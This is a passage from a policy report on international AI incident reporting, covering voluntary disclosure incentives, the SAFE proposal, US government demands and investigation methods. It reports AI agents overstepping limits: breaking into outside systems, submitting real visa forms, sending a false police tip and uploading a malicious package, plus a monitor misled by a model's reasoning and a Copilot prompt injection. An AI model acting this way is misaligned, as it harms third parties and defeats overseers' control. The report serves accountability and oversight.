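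Shared forms are inexpensive and would reduce the need for translation, because Portuguese, Brazilian and Korean officials could all tick the same boxes. But they would do little for offices that know how to report but aren't allowed to.

Training and practice seem popular with participants. In the health survey, 85% of offices rated the WHO's regional workshops very or somewhat useful, and several asked for more simulation exercises. These ratings measure satisfaction, not results, and progress in public health has been slow. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* found that the delay before anyone discovered an outbreak fell by an average of 5.5% a year, and the time until the WHO verified it by 2.1%. At those rates, the first delay would halve in about 12 years and the second in about 33.

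Donors could speed up reporting by paying national offices for their results in unannounced drills. Paying for each report would give an office a reason to send trivial ones. In a drill, a clearinghouse could telephone each focal point at night with an invented incident, then record whether anyone answered and how long the notification took. If an office kept failing, developers, hospitals and other victims in that country could report directly to the clearinghouse until the office passed.

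### Whether direct reporting keeps weak offices weak

The objection to this last remedy is that local officials get no practice handling cases if companies and hospitals report straight to the clearinghouse, and the finance ministry sees no reason to pay for an office that nobody uses. The government may also lose track of what AI systems are doing to its citizens. Estonia offers some support for this view. Its minister argued for central oversight but also said that the decisions needed for national oversight could come at the start of the next parliament's term.

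Experience in public health suggests otherwise, though not conclusively. The WHO has been able to bypass national offices and use unofficial reports for nearly two decades. Over that period, detection in Africa has become faster and most focal points in the Western Pacific have learned to notify. The WHO's right to use other sources may even have helped, because a government that expects it to hear of an outbreak anyway has a reason to report first. Nobody knows how the same offices would have developed if the WHO had had to wait for their reports. Exclusive control has not produced strong offices in the EU, where 16 of 27 governments had not made a final choice 15 months after the deadline, but they had little reason to hurry once the EU postponed the reporting duty.

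Waiting for country C's office to improve would leave many incidents unrecorded, a drawback missing from the objection. Suppose the office's forwarding rate rises by ten percentage points a year, from 10% to 90%. With 100 incidents a year, the clearinghouse would miss 440 of them in the eight years before the office reached 90%. If direct reports captured only half of those, 220 more incidents would enter the record, many of them involving models that other countries also use.

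The office can avoid much of the harm if it receives a copy of every direct report from its country and remains responsible for following it up. Its staff would then see more cases than before. The clearinghouse could send the office its analysis of each case, which would also help train the staff, and could pair an inexperienced official with an investigator on loan for serious cases.

Someone in the country where the harm occurred would still need legal authority to demand records. If the patient had bled in country C and C had no working office, the clearinghouse could warn other hospitals, but nobody could demand the patient's medical notes.

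## Sharing incident information without enforcement

In countries where no office can demand records, a clearinghouse has only the information people volunteer. The same is often true in countries with strong authorities, because reporting laws cover few companies and mostly apply only once harm is confirmed. Developers volunteer information about some of their failures. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unwanted model behavior, such as hiding mistakes from users and uploading files to public websites. It also published rules for disclosing such incidents in future, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

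### Why a company might volunteer a report

OpenAI said examples of its own failures could help other developers find similar problems as their systems became equally capable, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It also hoped other companies would adopt similar rules, which would let it learn from their failures too.

Reputation is another reason. Critics had attacked OpenAI for disclosing earlier incidents late, and the company had plans, since delayed, to sell shares to the public.

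Companies that volunteer incident information can also forestall regulation, or at least shape it. OpenAI called its rules a first step towards an industry standard, and any company would prefer a standard it wrote itself. But OpenAI does not seem to be trying to avoid regulation altogether, since its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in October that it supported putting reporting rules into law, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

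American pilots have a fourth reason to report their own mistakes, because doing so can often spare them a penalty. AI developers have no such protection. A ship's master who reports a robbery through ReCAAP can expect help, but a developer that reports its own failure may be sued and get nothing useful in return.

A company that reports voluntarily also sets its own deadlines. OpenAI promises to publish a straightforward case within six business days and one that needs minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer, though these are the ones outsiders most need to hear about. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June. The company identified the breach in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September,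 when it wrote to a public email address. Lehane accepted that OpenAI should have been much faster. OpenAI has since promised to tell Singapore as soon as it is confident that an incident has happened there, but it has not committed to a deadline.

### What each firm gains and pays

Suppose ten developers each have one near miss a year. Reporting a near miss would save each of the other nine firms $1 million, because they could fix the same weakness before it caused harm. It would cost the reporting firm $3 million: $0.5 million in staff time, $1 million in lost customers, and $1.5 million in fines and lawsuits.

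If all ten firms report, each gains $9 million from the others' reports and pays $3 million for its own, so it ends up $6 million ahead. But a firm that stays silent while the others report gains the full $9 million. Each firm is $3 million better off staying silent whatever the others do, so if every firm follows its own interest, none will report and all will miss out on the $6 million.

The table shows what different rules would change for one firm if the other nine report. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

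| Rules | Cost of reporting | Net gain from reporting | Net gain from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Confidentiality and safe harbor | 0.5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| Reciprocity | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| All three | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

Confidentiality keeps the firm's customers from finding out, but a court could still demand the report. Safe harbor removes the legal cost. Even with both, a purely selfish firm would save half a million dollars by keeping quiet. Reciprocity, under which only firms that report can read the others' reports, is what makes reporting the better choice. It works if:

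number of other firms reporting × value of each report > cost of reporting

Without confidentiality and safe harbor, a scheme would be worth joining only if at least four other firms were already reporting, but with these protections one would be enough. The protections therefore matter most when a scheme is new and has few members.

Limiting access to those who contribute reports has two drawbacks. A firm could file a trivial report each year to keep its access, so someone has to judge whether the reports are useful. The rule would also shut out hospitals and other users that have nothing to contribute. A clearinghouse could send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve only the detailed analysis for contributors.

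The example so far ignores the chance that outsiders will discover an incident the firm has hidden. If discovery would cost the firm $10 million, it should report whenever the chance of discovery is above 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, even with no protection and no reciprocity. Firms should therefore be more willing to disclose incidents that left traces on other people's computers than incidents that stayed on their own. OpenAI's September disclosures are a partial exception, because some concerned behaviour during training that nobody outside the company could have seen.

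### The Frontier Model Forum and MITRE

The Frontier Model Forum's six members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. It covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and corrupted training data.
- **Threats:** people trying to break into models or manipulate them, and signs of their attacks.
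- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Members may use what they learn only for listed safety or security purposes. For example, a firm can use a rival's disclosure to test its own model for the same weakness, but not to make a better product. This restriction makes sharing less risky, as do the legal arrangements the Forum set up to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

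The Forum says that information shared in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. It gives no examples and doesn't say how many reports members shared or whether all six contributed. The agreement may well be useful, but outsiders can't tell how useful. It also wasn't designed to collect every incident. For example, a model filing a form on the wrong website doesn't fit neatly into the three categories. The Forum hopes to admit other developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

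MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a more open scheme in October 2024. Anyone can submit an AI incident through its website, and participating organisations receive the details with names removed. In return, MITRE considers submitting organisations for membership.

Such schemes depend on people knowing about them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says that few members of the public know about MITRE and similar bodies, and that many people who find a jailbreak post it on social media instead. Someone who finds a flaw affecting several companies' models must also report it to each company separately.

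### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed voluntary proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, published it on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft.

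Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists incidents that members would have to report, including an AI system entering another organisation's system without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a real target after its operator suspects that it has no authority to do so. Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an incident even if the AI believed it was in a simulation, as happened in some of the summer's break-ins.

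| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Tell customers whose data may have leaked |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

These deadlines would have made little difference once OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach, because the company went public two days after finding the stolen credentials. They would have sped up the Australian case if OpenAI had complied, but SAFE could not have forced it to. Even if OpenAI had identified that breach on the last day of August, its confidential report would have been due on 4 September, six days before it told Australia.

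Members would also have to keep detailed evidence, including the instructions given to an agent, the tools it used and its login credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that surrounds an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. He also said that SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's system collects written accounts from pilots and other aviation staff, whereas accident investigators with legal powers read flight recorders. SAFE would ask companies to share detailed records of their agents' activity voluntarily.

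SAFE would offer companies little protection in return. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a critical commentary, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The records a company keeps so that others can learn could therefore help someone sue it. The 30-day public report also limits how long an incident stays confidential. In the example of the ten developers, SAFE would remove little of the $3 million cost. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". The alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about attacks.

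That habit may be weaker among the most important companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE was not yet a working exchange.

### The visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a relatively minor failure. During testing, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The applications were incomplete, so the State Department didn't process them.

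On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department about an incident, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The next day it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers this incident and others. The report says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that the company had notified each government agency involved. It does not name the agencies, partly at the request of the organisations affected.

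At least 130 days passed between the first application and the notice to the State Department. The White House said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so most of the delay came before the company knew about them. Anthropic was also slow to notice a false tip about a homicide that another of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. It found the tip 72 days later and told the police in early October. The tip had gone to spam and did no harm, but the police called the delay "unacceptable". Promising to report incidents quickly doesn't help much if a company takes months to notice them.

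The State Department already had the 20 applications and might have traced them to Anthropic eventually, so the company had a reason to come forward besides its stated belief in transparency. But the White House's response may make the next company hesitate. In a statement, it described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Nobody had suggested that Anthropic meant to deceive the State Department.

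### The White House's demand

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, said in a statement that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It presented this as a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that refuse. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

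At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, got the job of designing a way for companies to give the government early warnings of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*).

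Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. They would have to use existing law, and legal experts doubt that laws on product liability and hacking fit AI developers well, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. The agencies might be able to use those laws to punish a company for what its model did, but it is harder to see how they could punish the company for not telling the White House about it.

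The government can also pressure companies with export controls. Michael has threatened to use them against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat is serious because the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models in June. It could also backfire. After the June restrictions, a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government. A company will report more readily if it knows in advance how the government will use its report.

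The day after the task force met, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that is much more specific about what to report. As Hoefer explains, it defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can qualify without harming outsiders, but not if the agent misbehaved mainly because an attacker tricked it. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for reporting them to the agencies. The visa applications would probably qualify as a control incident, although no AI law seems to have required Anthropic to report them.

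### A channel between the United States and China

Governments could also warn each other voluntarily. After President Trump's 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced that the two countries would begin an official dialogue on AI. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose adding a channel for urgent incidents.

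The channel would carry technical facts about emergencies that threaten both countries, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control or criminals who have stolen a model's weights. It would not cover deliberate attacks by either government, accusations about who was responsible, or intelligence. The hospital's case would be far too small to qualify, because Karson and Koh include only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response.

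They suggest that the State Department run the American side of the channel with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests the leading companies' models. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military channels. Existing lines are also slow and unreliable. The two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice to arrange a call on their telephone link. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

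The channel would be voluntary, so either government could withhold a notice without breaking any commitment, perhaps to protect a company or hide a weakness. It might also not know about the incident, because neither country has a well-developed system for domestic incident reporting. Karson and Koh think the risks are growing too fast to wait for those systems. They recommend regular exchanges in quiet periods, which would at least show each side whether the other answers.

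They do not discuss deliberately false notices, which are also a risk. A government could describe its own cyberattack as a runaway model, or exaggerate a flaw so that the other country switches off a useful system. The best protection is to require details that the recipient can check. If a government reports that an escaped agent is attacking power companies from certain servers, American officials can look for traffic from those servers before deciding whether to believe the rest of the notice. Searching does little harm even if the notice is false, but shutting down a model could do much more, so it should require evidence from other sources.

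### Confidential reporting in aviation and shipping

Two American transport programmes show how a government can protect voluntary reports. NASA's aviation system takes reports mostly from individuals, while SafeMTS collects near-miss reports from shipping companies.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SafeMTS |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | Shipping companies |
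| Who holds the data | NASA | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| Protection | NASA removes names, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties | A confidentiality law for official statistics |
| What the public sees | Individual reports without names, safety bulletins | Combined findings |
| Participation | More than two million reports since 1975 | Eight companies, 19,161 records for 2020–2024 |

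Suppose a pilot accidentally flies into restricted airspace. She sends NASA a report within ten days, and NASA removes her name and returns a stamped slip as proof that she filed it. The regulator can't use the report against her. It may still learn of the mistake from radar and record a violation, but if she produces the slip, it won't fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if she acted deliberately, if there was a crime or an accident, or if the regulator has found that she broke the rules in the past five years.

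This protection is narrower than "immunity", the term TinyFish uses for it. It also gives the pilot a reason to report, because she benefits from her own report even if nobody else files one. In the example of the ten developers, a similar incentive would make reporting benefit a developer instead of leaving it worse off. Reciprocity would then be unnecessary, and NASA can let everyone read the reports.

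SafeMTS relies on confidentiality instead. The statistics law that protects its data bars the government from using them for regulation or law enforcement, and an official who deliberately reveals a company's identity can go to prison. The programme ran a pilot in 2023. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis* (2025), it had combined five years of records from eight companies by the end of 2025.

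That works out at about 480 near misses per company per year, which is a lot, but the eight companies are a small part of the American maritime industry. As with the railway version of NASA's system, strong protection and a neutral operator have not been enough to persuade most firms to join. The companies that did join seem to have kept good records before the pilot, since many of their reports predate it.

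Companies could report near misses to an AI clearinghouse under a confidentiality law, as in SafeMTS. Engineers could also report on their own behalf, as pilots do. For example, an engineer who noticed OpenAI's agents using the package service as a message board could have told the clearinghouse without waiting for the company's lawyers. A regulator's promise not to suspend licences would protect few engineers, because most don't need a licence. They would need protection from being fired or sued by their employers.

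### Selective records

The main objection to voluntary reporting is that companies choose what to report, and can report only what they notice. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) points out that AI companies may not monitor their models well enough to catch dangerous behaviour. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until days after Hugging Face detected the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the same breach to argue for stronger requirements to share information.

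This objection is correct, and voluntary reports are no better than press coverage for comparing companies. OpenAI and Anthropic may have disclosed many incidents in 2026 because they look harder for incidents than their competitors or are more open about what they find. A ranking based on such reports would put honest companies at a disadvantage and give them a reason to report less.

A selective record can still be useful for learning. One honest account was enough for other developers to find out that an agent can go to the real form when a practice form fails to load.

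Outside checks could show how selectively companies report incidents. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force, has said that the government will not just wait for companies to report on themselves, and has suggested using independent auditors (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). If auditors picked 50 incidents at random from a company's internal log and found that it had reported 30, they could estimate that it reports about 60% of the incidents it knows about, give or take 14 percentage points. Incidents the company never detected would not be in the log, so a clearinghouse would also need reports from victims and independent researchers.

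### Safe harbor and accountability

Critics of safe harbor worry that a careless company could escape responsibility just by filing a report. The worry is reasonable, particularly for companies with good lawyers. Hoefer notes that a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and when, which is what an injured person needs to prove in court.

The limits in the aviation system answer part of this objection. The waiver covers honest mistakes but not accidents, and the regulator can still use evidence from other sources. Similar rules at the Portuguese hospital would protect the pharmacist's report of the error she caught. The patient who bled could still sue, and could use his medical records and the Dutch firm's logs as evidence. The only evidence he could not use would be what the firm wrote for the clearinghouse. That might include something he could not find elsewhere, but the firm might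 never have written it down without the protection.

A safe harbor for AI developers would need one more limit, because a developer can report a weakness and leave it in place, whereas a pilot's mistake is usually over by the time she reports it. If OpenAI had reported its agents' forbidden internet access in May and received protection, that protection should not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Protection could expire after a set period unless the company shows that it has fixed the problem or stopped the activity that caused it.

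An international clearinghouse can promise to keep a report confidential, but only governments can waive penalties or keep the report out of court. A US waiver would not bind a Portuguese court. Until several countries pass matching laws, a developer that sells its model worldwide will have to assume that its report can be used against it somewhere.

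## Investigation and feedback after a report arrives

When a report like the Portuguese hospital's reaches a clearinghouse, staff have to decide how urgent it is before they know whether it is accurate. They then ask for evidence, work out the cause, compare the case with earlier ones and issue a warning. They also need to check whether anyone followed the warning.

### Triage

Ranking reports by severity can put them in the wrong order. Suppose two arrive together. In one, a patient died because of a product that the vendor has since withdrawn. In the other, a pharmacist caught a double dose from an assistant that 400 hospitals use every day. Staff should start with the near miss, even though the death is worse, because a warning about the withdrawn product would protect nobody now. They also can't rely on severity ratings from the companies involved because, as Sidhu and colleagues point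 out, there is no standard system for classifying AI incidents.

Some evidence is stored only briefly or not at all. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing.

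In the earlier example, a report sent through the national office reached the clearinghouse on day 26. If the American developer deleted its logs after 30 days, staff would have four days to ask for them. Their first message to the developer should therefore ask it to keep everything, and they should send it before anyone has verified the report.

### The evidence to ask for

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. They adapted it from methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error, and it treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. The causes fall into three groups:

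- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

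Investigators need three kinds of evidence to tell these apart. Much of it is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should include in its report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, with private details removed | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the scaffolding, with times |
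| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, harmless settings | Training details, a log of changes and, in serious cases, secure access to the system |
| Tool information | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What the agent did with each tool, what came back, and any errors |

Public accounts of incidents usually lack the logs needed to work out why a system failed. In 2025 researchers found that an attacker could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories make clear that Copilot's filters failed, but not whether the underlying model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Without the logs, outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's fix dealt with the right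 problem.

### Tracing the double dose

Suppose the note in the Portuguese patient's file said: "Pause 2.5 mg. If the scan shows no bleeding, restart at 5 mg." The assistant renewed the drug at 5 mg before the patient had been scanned. At least three explanations fit:

| Possible cause | Type | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dutch firm's software shortened the note, so the model received only "restart at 5 mg" | System factor, which led to an error of observation | Log of the text that the software passed to the model | Pass on whole notes |
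| The hospital's records listed the scan as done when it was only booked | Contextual factor | What the records system returned that day | Check for a scan result, not a booking |
| The model received the whole note and treated a conditional restart as an order | Cognitive error of understanding | The model's written reasoning, and repeated tests | Retrain the model; have a pharmacist check restarts |

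The logs show that the software had shortened the note. The case stays open because the clinic in Brazil has reported a similar error, and its vendor's software passes on whole notes. The clearinghouse therefore asks the developer to run the model again with both versions of the Portuguese note. One run of each would prove little, since AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a government workshop where this problem was raised.

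The model wrongly renews the drug in 90 of 100 runs with the shortened note and in six of 100 runs with the whole note. The Dutch firm's software made the error 15 times as likely, but the model also has a weakness that affects every vendor that uses the model. If investigators had stopped at the first explanation, they would have fixed the problem in Portugal but left the Brazilian patients at risk.

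Investigators should also ask why nobody at the hospital caught the error. If a pharmacist was approving 200 renewals a day without reading them, a better model would make mistakes less frequent but would not fix the review. For this reason, Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of approvals and design decisions as well as technical logs.

Sometimes even the developer can't isolate a cause. After an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

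### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

In September 2026 Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during hacking tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July it had described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their targets as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly.

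In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked login credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

Anthropic tested the model's explanation by replaying parts of the record. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the record from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only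 an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

The assessment also produced a lesson that other developers could use immediately. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Another lesson, from the fourth incident, is that tests should give a model a way to stop. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit before it attacked an outside machine.

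Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, but it now says that removing certain training exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Some of these exercises taught models to accept failure rather than get around a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 both with and without the exercises, and released the version without them, which employees had found much more usable. An outside investigator might never have learned of the other version unless someone at the company mentioned it.

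### What an outsider would still need to check

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed some that also involved internet access. Staff found the missed records while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator, and one of them contained the fourth incident. Having to show evidence to outsiders can therefore make a company's own investigation more thorough.

The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. But an automated first stage, which looked for signs of internet access such as web addresses, discarded about 98% of them. Checking a random sample of the discarded records could still leave many incidents undetected. If METR read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one, which would still allow for more than 400,000 such records. A better test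 would be to hide some altered records of attacks among the others and count how many the search found. The search did find the four known incidents again, but its designers already knew what those looked like.

Language models did much of the grading in Anthropic's experiments, and staff could not check all of it by hand. An outsider could regrade a sample using another company's model. The outsider should also get logs from the attacked organisations, since Anthropic's records show only what its models sent and received.

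METR's agreement with Anthropic, which initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. Even with this access, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on a different subject, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms did at least allow METR to say that this evidence had been redacted.

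The company under investigation may also decide what the investigators examine. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July, two months after an agent had first tried to reach the internet. A clearinghouse should let its investigators choose the period they examine.

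### Federal practices and GovAI's proposals

In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary guidance that covers much of this process. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the guidance's ten practices, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. GovAI's recommendations, published a month before the guidance, would make several of the steps compulsory.

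| | Federal practices | GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Keep model weights, training checkpoints, logs and blocked actions as far as the investigation needs them | Rules should specify what developers must keep |
| Investigator | The developer, with people verifying key facts and models from another family cross-checking | Independent investigators for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses |
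| Identifying the agent | Tamper-resistant logs that allow staff to reconstruct its actions | More reliable ways to attribute an action to an agent |
| Follow-up | Confirm that new controls would have caught the incident before restarting | Developers must plan repairs, someone must check them, and the industry must learn the lessons |

GovAI argues for independent investigations because the voluntary investigations after the summer's incidents produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The EU's reporting rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI also wants regulators to test safe harbor for candid, early reports.

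Its recommendation on attribution responds to a problem seen in the Hugging Face attack, which the company disclosed before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. One solution would be to give every agent a digital identity that other systems can check. This would help with an agent that is using the wrong form, but an escaped agent using stolen credentials will look like their owner. Investigators would then depend on records kept by the system it entered.

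An executive at the security company Mitiga similarly argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that investigators should treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than as evidence. The article also criticises the federal practices for addressing the companies that train and test agents but not the organisations that agents break into. The practices do tell developers to share timelines and transcripts with those organisations, but victims cannot require this because the guidance is voluntary.

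The most useful suggestion in the federal guidance may be to replay the incident before restarting the system, to see whether the new controls would catch it. In the hospital case, the Dutch firm would run the original note and a few hundred similar ones through its corrected software before any hospital switched the assistant back on.

Keeping more evidence puts privacy at greater risk, because the logs of a prescription assistant, for example, are full of patients' medical details. The National Law Review article advises companies to reconcile the guidance with their privacy duties before an incident happens. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer only where incidents are more likely or could be more serious. A company could then delete the logs of a restaurant-booking agent after a month and keep those of a prescription assistant for a year.

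### Replies, recommendations and follow-up

ECRI investigates every submission to its free, confidential medical reporting network and replies to the sender. The reply gives the sender a reason to report again and a chance to correct the investigators if they have misunderstood what happened.

ECRI runs a separate patient-safety organisation that has gathered more than eight million reports of safety events, far too many to investigate one by one. An AI clearinghouse would probably also need to investigate a few reports fully and search the rest for patterns. It could still send every reporter a short answer, such as "we have 11 similar cases and have asked the developer for logs".

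ECRI can't enforce the recommendations in its hazard reports, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, can't enforce its own either. But US law gives the transport secretary 90 days to respond to each recommendation the board makes to the Department of Transportation, and the board publicly records whether it considers the response acceptable. An AI clearinghouse, or an investigation agency of the kind CSET proposes, could do the same with developers.

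Without follow-up, a clearinghouse can easily overestimate the effect of a warning. Suppose it warns 400 hospitals to check restarted blood thinners, and 200 reply that they have added the check. Its staff visit 20 of those 200 and find the check working in 15. If the 20 are typical of the hospitals that replied, about 150 of the 400 hospitals are protected, or 38%.

### Whether reporting reduces harm

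The theory behind incident reporting is persuasive, and its most famous example comes from aviation. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the instructions for landing at Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not get the warning. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States set up its confidential reporting system for aviation soon afterwards.

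Flying has become far safer since then, but it is hard to tell from the accident rate how much reporting contributed. Over the same period, airlines installed alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, bought more reliable engines, and improved their training. Some of these changes drew on incident reports, and others would have happened anyway.

A better measurement comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 10.1% fall in identity-theft complaints under breach-reporting laws, which is evidence that a duty to report can reduce harm. But companies may have tightened their security because they feared scrutiny, without learning anything from one another's reports. The result is therefore stronger evidence for holding companies accountable than for setting up a clearinghouse.

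ECRI has run its network for more than 50 years, but its announcement of the AI pathway includes no estimate of how many injuries the network has prevented. A count of hazard reports would measure ECRI's work rather than its effect on patients.

AI already has an example of a safety gain that people could wrongly credit to an investigation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the investigation, and it attributes the decline in such reasoning to training changes it made independently of the investigation.

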